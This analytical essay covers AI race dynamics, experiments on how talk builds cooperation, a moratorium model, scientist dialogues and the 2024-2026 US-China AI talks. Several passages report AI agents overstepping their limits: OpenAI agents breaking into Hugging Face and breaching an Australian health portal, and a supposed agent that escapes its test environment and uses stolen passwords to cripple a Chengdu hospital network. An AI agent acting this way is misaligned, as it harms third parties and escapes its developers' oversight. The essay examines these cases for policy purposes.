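The AI cases don't settle the matter. OpenAI said GPT-5 improved on several of the weaknesses Anthropic had found, but it launched the model before either company published its results and was already working on those problems. Its pause after the Hugging Face break-in followed an accident as well as a disclosure, and it might have paused even if nobody outside the company had known. The effect of California's law is also hard to test, because the law took effect for nearly all the leading American developers on the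 same day, leaving no similar group of companies to compare them with.

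## How talking changes what parties believe and want

Rivals who only read each other's reports can't ask what a phrase means or offer something in return. In conversation they can do both, which could relieve race pressure in several ways:

| What talk can change | How this affects the race |
|---|---|
| A false belief about a rival's intentions | A party that wrongly expects the other to race may learn that it would slow down |
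| The estimate of the danger | A party that fears disaster more expects to gain less by racing alone |
| The meaning of words and thresholds | Both sides can recognise a broken promise |
| Personal contacts | In a crisis, each side knows whom to call and how far to believe them |
| Enmity | A party that could live with a rival's success takes fewer risks to prevent it |

The best evidence is about beliefs, because experimenters can let some players talk and keep others apart.

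### Two minutes of conversation

Since the late 1950s, researchers have used social dilemmas to study talk. In these games, the best known of which is the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by acting selfishly, but all of them do better if everyone cooperates. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, reviewed 130 such experiments spanning 35 years and found that theories of pure self-interest failed worst at explaining the effect of language.

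*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 results and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation (d = 1.01), a large effect for a psychology experiment. Talking face to face had a much larger effect (d = 1.21) than written messages (d = 0.46). Communication also helped more in larger groups, but its effect did not differ significantly between talking before the game and talking during it. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015), citing this review and one other, put the average gain in cooperation at 40 percentage points.

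He and colleagues then tried to find out why talk works. They paired 334 people in Amsterdam for a single prisoner's dilemma, which paid each player 8 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 12 and the other got nothing.

| Contact before choosing | Players who cooperated |
|---|---|
| None (the pair met only afterwards) | 21% |
| Ten seconds together in silence | Slightly more than 21% |
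| Two minutes of talk, but no promises | 43% |
| Two minutes of free talk | 77% |

An estimated 74% of the gain came from players recognising that their partner was the cooperative type, and the rest came from their reluctance to break a promise. Just seeing the other person made almost no difference.

Many people are conditional cooperators, who would rather cooperate with someone who cooperates than exploit them. If they cared only about money, recognising a cooperative partner in a prisoner's dilemma wouldn't lead them to cooperate, because defecting against that partner pays 12 instead of 8. Their preferences make the game a stag hunt for them, so talk can raise their estimate that the other will cooperate (the p of the opening section) to the level where cooperating is the better choice. *Does communication increase the precision of beliefs?* (Bruttel and Petrishcheva, 2024), which reports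 another prisoner's dilemma experiment, also found that communication made people more optimistic about their partners.

Talk doesn't always help. According to *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025), its effect often fades among strangers who meet once, but tends to last when the same people play repeatedly. Agranov (2024), in *Communication in stag hunt games*, found that communication made stag hunts more efficient when both players gained from the better outcome, and otherwise did little. In *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, strangers made public statements before a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation fell when they could publicly commit themselves to an action. Spencer and Russell (2025), in *When words fail*, found more cooperation without communication than with it. Talk still helps on average, but these exceptions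 make it unsafe to assume that every meeting between rivals will do some good.

### A promise that anyone would make

Aumann's objection, discussed earlier in relation to announced pauses, is that a promise of restraint proves little if the party making it gains from its rival's restraint whether or not it keeps the promise. The objection is weaker if a party's payoff from racing is the same whatever its rival does. A party that meant to race would then gain nothing by misleading its rival, so its promises would be easier to believe. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, compared the two kinds of game. Their 160 subjects in Manchester played ten rounds against changing partners, and in some sessions both players first announced their intentions by computer.

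| | Safe choice pays the same whatever the partner does | Each player always wants the partner to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated, without messages | 2% of the time | 5.5% |
| Both cooperated, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Players who cooperated after both had promised to | Over 96% | Under 50% |

Aumann predicted this. In the second game, cooperating is worthwhile only if the partner is at least 87.5% likely to cooperate too. Players who announced that they would cooperate did so just 45% of the time, so their partners were right to doubt them.

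*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) found nearly the opposite result with the same kind of game. Students in Barcelona played in pairs. One player wrote on a slip of paper that they intended to play A or B, and the other read it before choosing.

| Condition | Both players cooperated |
|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | 16% |
| Stag hunt, sender acts first and then writes the message | 38% |
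| Stag hunt, sender writes the message first and then acts | 86% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, sender writes the message first and then acts | 2% |

Charness used three versions of the stag hunt, in which cooperating was worthwhile only if a player was at least 67%, 83% or 88% sure that the other would cooperate. The results were almost the same in all three, because senders who promised to cooperate kept their word 94% of the time. When Charness repeated the experiment with the payoffs from Manchester, both players cooperated in 84% of rounds, so the payoffs can't explain why the two studies disagree. The Manchester players sent messages simultaneously and by computer, and either difference might have made promises less convincing. The students in the two studies may also have differed.

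Results from the prisoner's dilemma were much less encouraging. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 rounds and kept that promise in only 7 of them. Writing a promise down was not enough to make people keep it when breaking it paid better.

Promises also had much less effect when everyone knew that the sender had already decided. On the strictest test, the result did not differ significantly from having no messages. A company that opens talks after ordering the chips for its next training run is in a similar position, because rivals will suspect that it has already made its choice and is talking only to influence theirs.

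Parties also weigh what others say against evidence of what they have done. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2000) let some players receive a message from their partner and showed others what their partner had done in the previous round with a different player.

| Game | No information | Message | Partner's last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 22% cooperated | 40% | 40% |
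| Stag hunt | 61% | 84% | 76% |

In this stag hunt, the safe choice paid 55 whatever the other player did, so Aumann's objection did not apply and promises were credible. Communication worked much better in this prisoner's dilemma than in the Barcelona experiment, perhaps because a player gained only 10 points by exploiting a cooperative partner, compared with 30 in Barcelona. If so, a promise to slow down is most useful when racing alone offers only a small advantage.

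### From students to states

The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to companies and governments. The students knew the payoffs and agreed on them, whereas the parties to an AI race disagree about how large the prize and the danger are. Most of the students also risked only a few euros, pounds or dollars.

The main mechanism that He and colleagues found is especially hard to transfer to governments and companies. Two people in a room can each judge whether the other is cooperative and then make their own choice. A diplomat or a safety researcher may be sincere but have no control over what their government or company does. Leaders have more control, but investors or a board can replace a chief executive, and voters can replace a president. Companies also communicate with rivals largely through blog posts and interviews, which are closer to the written messages that had the smaller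 effect in Balliet's review.

Other differences from the laboratory make talk more likely to work. The leading developers deal with one another for years, and one with a reputation for breaking promises could lose future agreements. Charness suggested that reputation might make coordination easier outside the laboratory. Negotiators can also say more than one sentence and ask for proof.

The difference between the games does carry over. Talk works well when both sides already prefer joint restraint to racing alone, and badly when one of them would gain a lot by cheating. So it helps to ask whether a conversation could change what the parties want before asking whether it could build trust.

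### The point at which a moratorium pays

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that fear of disaster could make a moratorium on superintelligence serve a state's own interests. In their model, two states each choose to pause or to race. Pausing removes the risk of disaster, while a state that races and wins causes a disaster with a probability of 15%. Four quantities determine what each state prefers:

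| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability gap (Δ) | How far the leader is ahead; 0 means level |
| Winner's advantage (W) | How much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely, from 0 to 1 |
| Cost of losing control (C) | How bad a disaster is, when a safe win is worth 1 |
| Uncertainty (σ) | How weakly a lead determines who wins |

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a disaster is worth −C. W corresponds to enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but here a disaster can be much worse than losing.

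If the rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15 / σ)) × q − 1,

where q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. For level rivals with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, q is 0.5 and the condition becomes C ≥ 1.6. A moratorium therefore pays, provided that the other side joins, once losing control of AI is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good.

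If the rival races, pausing is better when

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (exp(0.15 / σ) − 1) × q − 1,

which is about 8.9 for the same two states. Above that level each would pause even if the other didn't. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, and below 1.6 both race. The thresholds change with the circumstances:

| Situation | C at which pausing pays if the rival pauses | C at which pausing pays whatever the rival does |
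|---|---|---|
| Level rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, but W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The same, but σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with a gap of 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Always pays | 1.4 |
| Laggard in the same race | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With a gap of 0.2 and C between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". A leader that talks only about its own fears may therefore talk itself into stopping without persuading the laggard, the state that most needs to be persuaded.

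The model also reveals how shared fear and trust work together. Putting its payoffs for level rivals into the trust condition from the opening section gives the confidence that each state needs in the other before it will pause:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 1 | No confidence is enough |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 9 | None; pausing is better anyway |

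If one government estimates C at 3 and the other at 1, the second will race, so the first will too, however much each believes the other's promises. If discussing the evidence raised the second government's estimate to 3, each would pause if it thought the other was about as likely to pause as not. Two governments that distrust each other might still think that and pause, although few would do so with estimates of 2.

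Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know C, and leave differing beliefs about it to later work. But they argue that the perceived danger is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and government action since 2023. One of their examples is President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. So concern among researchers and the public can grow while a government's estimate of C falls.

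"Moratorium" is also too strong a word for what the model describes. In the formulas, a state that pauses can still win the race, because it keeps advancing, more slowly and without risk. The model therefore compares careful with reckless development, and offers little evidence about whether states would accept a ban under which nobody wins. Similarly, σ measures how much luck matters. Roussel and colleagues interpret it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but somebody always wins in their formula. Since nobody can measure C to the nearest whole number, the thresholds are best read as an illustration of how fear changes incentives.

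### What Pugwash did

Governments rarely revise their view of a danger because a rival tells them to, but scientists who know each other's work may be more convincing. The Pugwash Conferences are the longest-running test of this idea. In 1955, Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on scientists to discuss the danger of nuclear war. In July 1957, 22 participants, including Americans and Soviets, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash for the first conference. The Nobel Committee gave the organisation and its co-founder Joseph Rotblat the Peace Prize in 1995.

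Admirers credit Pugwash with helping to bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The United States wanted inspectors to check for secret underground tests, but the Soviet Union saw inspections as a cover for spying. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic earthquake detectors as a partial substitute. By December the idea had reached Khrushchev, who offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet soil, along with two or three inspections a year.

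The United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on the number of inspections, so the 1963 test ban treaty left underground tests legal and banned the kinds they could detect from a distance. The bargaining also showed how talk can create a false belief. Khrushchev thought an American negotiator had told a Soviet official that two to four inspections would be enough. The American denied it, Washington kept asking for more, and Khrushchev felt misled.

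Pugwash meetings between scientists may have helped change Soviet leaders' minds about missile defence. Many of those leaders thought such defences were plainly good. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that they would only drive the other side to build more missiles. Soviet participants resisted this argument, and their premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still arguing for missile defences when he met President Johnson in 1967. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty restricting them. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits contacts between scientists with much of this change. He also argues that the centralised Soviet state made it hard for outsiders to reach the leaders, but allowed those leaders to act quickly once persuaded.

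There are other possible explanations. The Soviet system around Moscow was expensive and worked poorly, and the United States had begun to build its own defences, so Soviet leaders had a practical reason to want limits. Officials of the two governments were also discussing the subject directly. Some Western officials dismissed Pugwash as a propaganda exercise because Soviet delegates needed their government's approval to attend. But this approval was also useful, because it meant the delegates were people the government trusted and who could report back to it.

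Pugwash contacts also served as a private channel between governments. In 1967 Henry Kissinger, then a professor at Harvard, sent American messages to North Vietnam through Herbert Marcovitch, a French scientist he knew from Pugwash, and Marcovitch's friend Raymond Aubrac. The exchange continued for months, but neither government was ready to accept the other's terms, and no negotiations followed.

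The historical record supports the claim that scientists invented proposals that officials later considered, and gave officials arguments they might not have heard otherwise. It is much harder to show that a treaty would have failed without the scientists.

### A common language and a shared assessment for AI

Chinese and Western scientists have tried to do something similar for AI through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their participants include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, and they held four meetings between October 2023 and July 2025:

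| Meeting | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, Britain, October 2023 | Coordinated action on safety and more money for safety research |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines, such as AI that copies or improves itself without human approval |
| Venice, September 2024 | Preparation for emergencies, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Proof of safety before deployment, red lines that others can verify, and research on AI that is safe by design |

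Expert talks can settle what a red line means. A promise to stop "if the model becomes dangerous" commits nobody to anything until the parties agree on what counts as dangerous. Nuclear experts faced the same problem. In 2008 American and Chinese scientists published a joint glossary of about 1,000 nuclear terms, partly because familiar words misled people. For example, the usual Chinese translation of "deterrence" also suggests coercion. The Beijing statement named kinds of behaviour to prohibit, but it didn't set the test scores or measurements that would show when an AI model had crossed a line.

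Anyone can check who signed these statements and what they proposed, but their influence is uncertain. Two months after the Beijing meeting, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. The timing suggests that the scientists may have influenced the companies, but Anthropic had already published such thresholds in 2023, so the companies also had another example to follow.

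The Singapore Consensus set priorities for AI safety research. It came out of an April 2025 meeting in Singapore of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff from American frontier developers and researchers from leading Chinese institutions. The priorities cover assessing the risks of an AI system, building systems that people can trust, and controlling them after deployment. The participants also argued that rivals could cooperate where a safety advance gives nobody much of a competitive edge, as competing aircraft makers do on accidents. Governments can use this kind of agreement to identify which exchanges they can allow without losing much. The consensus didn't commit any company to spend more on safety or to slow down.

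The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing to an official shared estimate of the danger. Governments commissioned it at the first AI safety summit in 2023, and Bengio leads the writing. Ninety-six experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025, with an advisory panel that included nominees of 30 countries, among them China and the United States. The second edition followed in February 2026, but Time magazine reported that the United States had declined to back it.

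The International AI Safety Report describes evidence and leaves policy to governments. It also doesn't settle the value of C, the number that matters most in the moratorium model. The 2025 edition recorded that some experts consider a loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others think it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Two governments could therefore accept everything in the report and choose very different values of C. But agreeing on the evidence would narrow their dispute and make it harder for either to dismiss the other's fears as a trick.

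The assessment's influence on governments is easier to document than that of the unofficial dialogues, but the evidence mostly shows that governments took part. They asked for the assessment, nominated people to advise on it and received the results. Bengio also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for AI developers, so some of the same expertise went into a document with legal weight. None of this shows that a frontier developer delayed a model because of the assessment.

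### Rehearsing the race

Role-playing exercises let experts try out negotiations that haven't happened yet. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. The teams compete to develop "radically transformative" AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. They can negotiate freely, but they can also do secret research, spy and hack.

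The players talked a great deal but still deceived each other in most games. A team might sign a treaty against advancing AI before the safety research was finished, then keep advancing it in secret while publicly criticising others for unethical behaviour. Players agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly in only a few games. When they did, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. Cheating was harder when the players had put more effort into verification.

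Teams often began serious negotiations only near the end, when the decisive technology was close, and usually failed to find terms that satisfied both states. The best outcomes came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several simulated years and then agreed on rigorous verification.

Openness had mixed effects. Secret research encouraged espionage, and much depended on who could break into whose systems. But when all research was public, technology companies almost always raced to build on it. When players who were behind learned that a rival was close to the goal, they sometimes used cyber or military force to stop it. Players who believed only one side could win were often wrong, since several teams frequently reached the goal in the same final turn.

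After years of running the game, the facilitators themselves had become more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They considered guarantees for both democratic and non-democratic governments critical to a good outcome. Such a guarantee would lower W in the moratorium model, because losing would no longer mean subordination. It may also change behaviour more than friendly contact does, given that a silent meeting had little effect in Amsterdam.

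These sessions are useful for finding ways an agreement could fail, but not for estimating how often real agreements would fail. The three facilitators designed the game, judged the players' actions and wrote up their own impressions, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They also built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments intervened. Many players came from groups already worried about AI risk, and a player who cheats in an afternoon's game doesn't damage their real reputation.

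### Does calling it a race make it one?

Public rhetoric can undo progress made in private talks. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish the danger of an actual race from the danger of race rhetoric. Language about winning and losing makes other countries' progress look like a threat, even if those countries aren't racing. Governments then find it harder to discuss safety with them and easier to justify secrecy and haste. Their rivals respond to the haste, so the rhetoric can help create the race it describes. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended presenting AI instead as a shared project with benefits and dangers for everyone.

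The missile gap is a plausible precedent. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the United States was behind the Soviet Union in missiles. As president he oversaw a large build-up, even after better intelligence had shown that the United States was ahead. A politician who has promised to catch up may find it awkward to admit that the country isn't behind. But the build-up had other causes, so it's unclear how much Kennedy's campaign claims contributed to it.

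Defenders of the race metaphor reply that the competition would exist under any name. Roussel and colleagues quote a critique from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to work towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Changing the vocabulary would not change this spending, and a government that ignored it for the sake of polite language would be misleading its own public.

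Yet the money doesn't show what the winner would get. Alibaba could be investing to sell cloud computing, to catch up with American products or to dominate the world, and each motive would call for a different response. "Race" implies that the first to finish takes everything, which corresponds to a W of 1 in the moratorium model. For evenly matched rivals, lowering W to 0.7 halves how bad a disaster must be for a joint pause to be worthwhile, from 1.6 to 0.8. An official who has heard for years that second place means defeat may never ask whether the winner would really take everything. A Chinese counterpart who hears American leaders say this has good reason to assume that they will not pause.

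## Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese leaders first discussed the dangers of AI at length in November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel between the two capitals, and the presidents authorised talks for the following year. Those talks and their aftermath are the best available test of whether official dialogue can relieve race pressure between the two main rivals.

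### Geneva and Lima

The first talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and disappointed both delegations. Four participants told the Los Angeles Times that a large American team arrived with high hopes. The Chinese side treated the Americans' worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Washington had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 and did not intend to lift the restrictions. In its account of the meeting, China complained that the United States was suppressing the Chinese AI industry.

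Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thought they expected less from AI than Americans did, so talk of losing control seemed abstract to them. If he was right, better relations would not have been enough. In the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that thinks a loss of control would do little harm keeps racing no matter how much it trusts its rival.

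In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal", because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI. But neither government wanted to hand that decision to a machine, so the promise required little of them. It also did not slow anyone's AI development, and it included no way to check compliance.

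### The return of the talks

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but the administration preferred a lighter touch and showed little interest. The talks lapsed until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model whose hacking ability alarmed officials in both countries. Before President Trump visited Beijing in May, the two governments quietly discussed reviving the emergency channel.

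The two sides may have been alarmed for different reasons. American officials worried about what a model like Mythos could do to banks, hospitals and government databases. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official who took part in the Geneva talks, said that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", because they doubted that they could catch up. Fear of losing the race, unlike fear of a catastrophe, is not a reason to slow down.

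Talks still had little support in Washington. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in May that almost no American policymakers wanted formal talks with China on governing AI, because they believed the winner of the race would take everything. In June the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

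Three months later, on 20 September, Bessent himself proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York and kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. In the meantime, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which gave both governments a concrete example to discuss. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. They also negotiate over tariffs, so a trade dispute could easily interrupt the AI talks.

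Trump and Xi approved the plan in Washington a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are almost identical. Both establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They differ in two details:

- The American text promises the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text "in November 2026".
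- The American text refers to "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese text refers to AI.

The White House said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, still calls the technology AI. The difference could cause trouble if the texts are ever used to settle a dispute. Today's AI is not superintelligence as researchers define it, so under their definition an accident with one of today's agents would not be an "SI incident".

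A more serious gap is that neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent suggested that later rounds could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue but said the UN should have the central role in governing AI.

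### Shenzhen and the November round

On 10 November, in a speech in New York, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Sharing test methods would be more ambitious than a hotline. It could help both countries recognise a dangerous model without necessarily revealing how either builds its own models.

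Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, and that the United States had not yet published its own account. Xi said the two countries should make sure AI "remains under human control", according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

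Bessent told CNBC the day after the meeting that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, found no such agreement in any written statement. The foreign ministry's account does not mention limits on military systems either, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report.

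Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to any "major military operation". An army could satisfy the second version by having a general approve an offensive and then letting AI choose every target. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

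| Date | Commitment | Who put it on record |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, in writing |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Both governments, in writing |
| 10 November 2026 | Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent, in a speech, as something he expected |
| 19 November 2026 | More cooperation on AI, under human control | China, in writing |
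| 19 November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, on television |

Even if Bessent described the conversation accurately, Beijing could disown an agreement it never wrote down, and Chinese commanders have no text to follow.

The two sides had settled on 27 November for the dialogue's next round and were working out the agenda and participants, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the round as planned for that month. It is unclear whether officials met on the 27th, and neither government appears to have announced a result. The US government could argue that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen counted as the exchange it had promised "by November". If the round was delayed, that would be a poor sign, because a promise to meet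 is one of the easiest to keep.

### What an incident channel needs

The September agreement created a channel on paper. For a warning to travel from a laboratory in one country to a ministry in the other, six things have to work:

| Step | What it requires | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A company notices that its AI has escaped or caused harm | Partly exists; OpenAI missed several early signs before the July break-in |
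| Duty to report | The company has to tell its government quickly | Partly exists, through American state laws and Chinese cybersecurity rules |
| Threshold | Both governments agree on which incidents count | None published |
| Contact | Each side names an office that answers at any hour | None announced |
| Message | Both sides agree on what a warning contains | None published |
| Response | The recipient confirms receipt, investigates and replies | None published |

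Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold and probably assign technical staff to the channel. Under California's law, reports go to a state office rather than to the federal government. Since November 2025, China has required organisations that run computer networks to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Those rules mainly cover harm to an organisation's own systems, so they may not apply to a developer whose AI agent does damage abroad.

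The experts who spoke to VOA had different thresholds in mind. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a similar Chinese company, the incident would have met Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold gives early warning, but each government would have to report many embarrassing failures to a rival. With a high threshold, the first message may arrive when both governments are already in a crisis.

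### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes its test environment, uses stolen passwords to enter the network of a hospital in Chengdu and overloads the servers that hold patient records. This is plausible, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals.

By Saturday morning the doctors are using paper records and the hospital has alerted the authorities. Investigators trace the traffic to a data centre in Virginia, but they can't tell whether it comes from an intelligence agency, a criminal or a runaway AI agent. The agent's developer may not know that it is responsible. In July, OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in five days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China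 AI safety talks*, warned that it is unclear how one government would assure the other that such an attack was not deliberate.

With a working channel, the weekend could go like this:

1. The Chinese contact sends the time of the intrusion, the internet addresses involved and a description of the damage.
2. The American contact asks every large developer to compare those addresses with its own records.
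3. One developer finds a match, shuts down the agent and confirms this to the American contact.
4. The American contact sends Beijing a list of the machines that the agent entered and the passwords it used.
5. The hospital changes the passwords, checks the machines and confirms that the intrusion has stopped.

In this version the victim's government raises the incident first, so the channel can be useful even if the developer has noticed nothing. Its usefulness then depends on whether the American contact can get answers from private companies on a Saturday. Reporting laws alone would be too slow. If a developer took five days to recognise its own agent and then used all 15 days that California normally allows, it would report the incident 20 days after it began. Even under the state's 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life, the report would arrive on the sixth day.

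A denial from Washington alone would prove little, because a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too. The list of machines and passwords is better evidence because, as with the costly signals discussed earlier, a spy who handed it over would lose something, in this case access to the network. But a spy agency that had already been caught would have little left to lose, and might blame a runaway agent to escape the consequences. Beijing would therefore want the developer's records of what the agent did and why, which the developer would regard as secret. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

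The case could also be reversed, with a Chinese AI agent in an American hospital. Washington would then have to decide how much to believe Beijing's explanation about a company that American inspectors have never visited.

### The hotline and the rules at sea

The proposed channel is often compared to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, which was a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. The two governments agreed to set up the link the following June. They chose written messages because a hurried conversation through interpreters is easy to misunderstand. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages around the clock.

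The hotline helped during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft but not their purpose, and investigators in Chengdu had the same problem with the traffic they saw.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with smaller dangers. American and Soviet warships had harassed one another for years, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The navies agreed to keep their distance, use agreed signals and stop simulating attacks on each other's ships. They also exchanged information about incidents through naval attachés and met every year to review them. Sailors on both sides wanted to avoid collisions, the rules were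 simple enough to follow on a ship's bridge, and neither navy had to give up any ships. The annual meetings continued through the tense early 1980s.

China and the United States already have arrangements like these for their armed forces. Their navies held maritime safety talks in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit, and a working group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But these channels have failed during crises. In August 2022, Beijing cancelled the maritime talks to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and the talks did not resume until 2024. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The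 two governments would need to agree not to suspend an AI channel as a punishment.

The Cold War comparison has several limits. Unlike a warship, an AI agent has no flag to show which country it came from. It usually belongs to a company, and while a government knows roughly where its warships are, it may be the last to learn what an agent has done. An agent can also spread through a network in minutes, while the hotline was built for leaders who had hours to think. And both superpowers feared nuclear war after the Cuban crisis, whereas American and Chinese officials disagreed in Geneva about whether runaway AI was a real danger.

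The two Cold War agreements reduced the risk that an accident or a misunderstanding would start a war, but they did not end the arms race. The Soviet nuclear arsenal grew roughly tenfold between 1963 and the mid-1980s, while the hotline was operating. There is no reason to expect an AI channel to do more, since a government can report every escaped agent and still train its next model as fast as it can.

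### Progress, delay or trap

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, regards the dialogue as what diplomats call a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting either side's forces or technology. He thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows, but that talking could still help both governments understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal is for each country to explain how it sees those risks and what it can do about them at home. The talks would affect the race itself if they made Chinese officials take a loss of control more seriously than they did in Geneva. So far there is no public evidence that anyone's estimate of that risk has changed.

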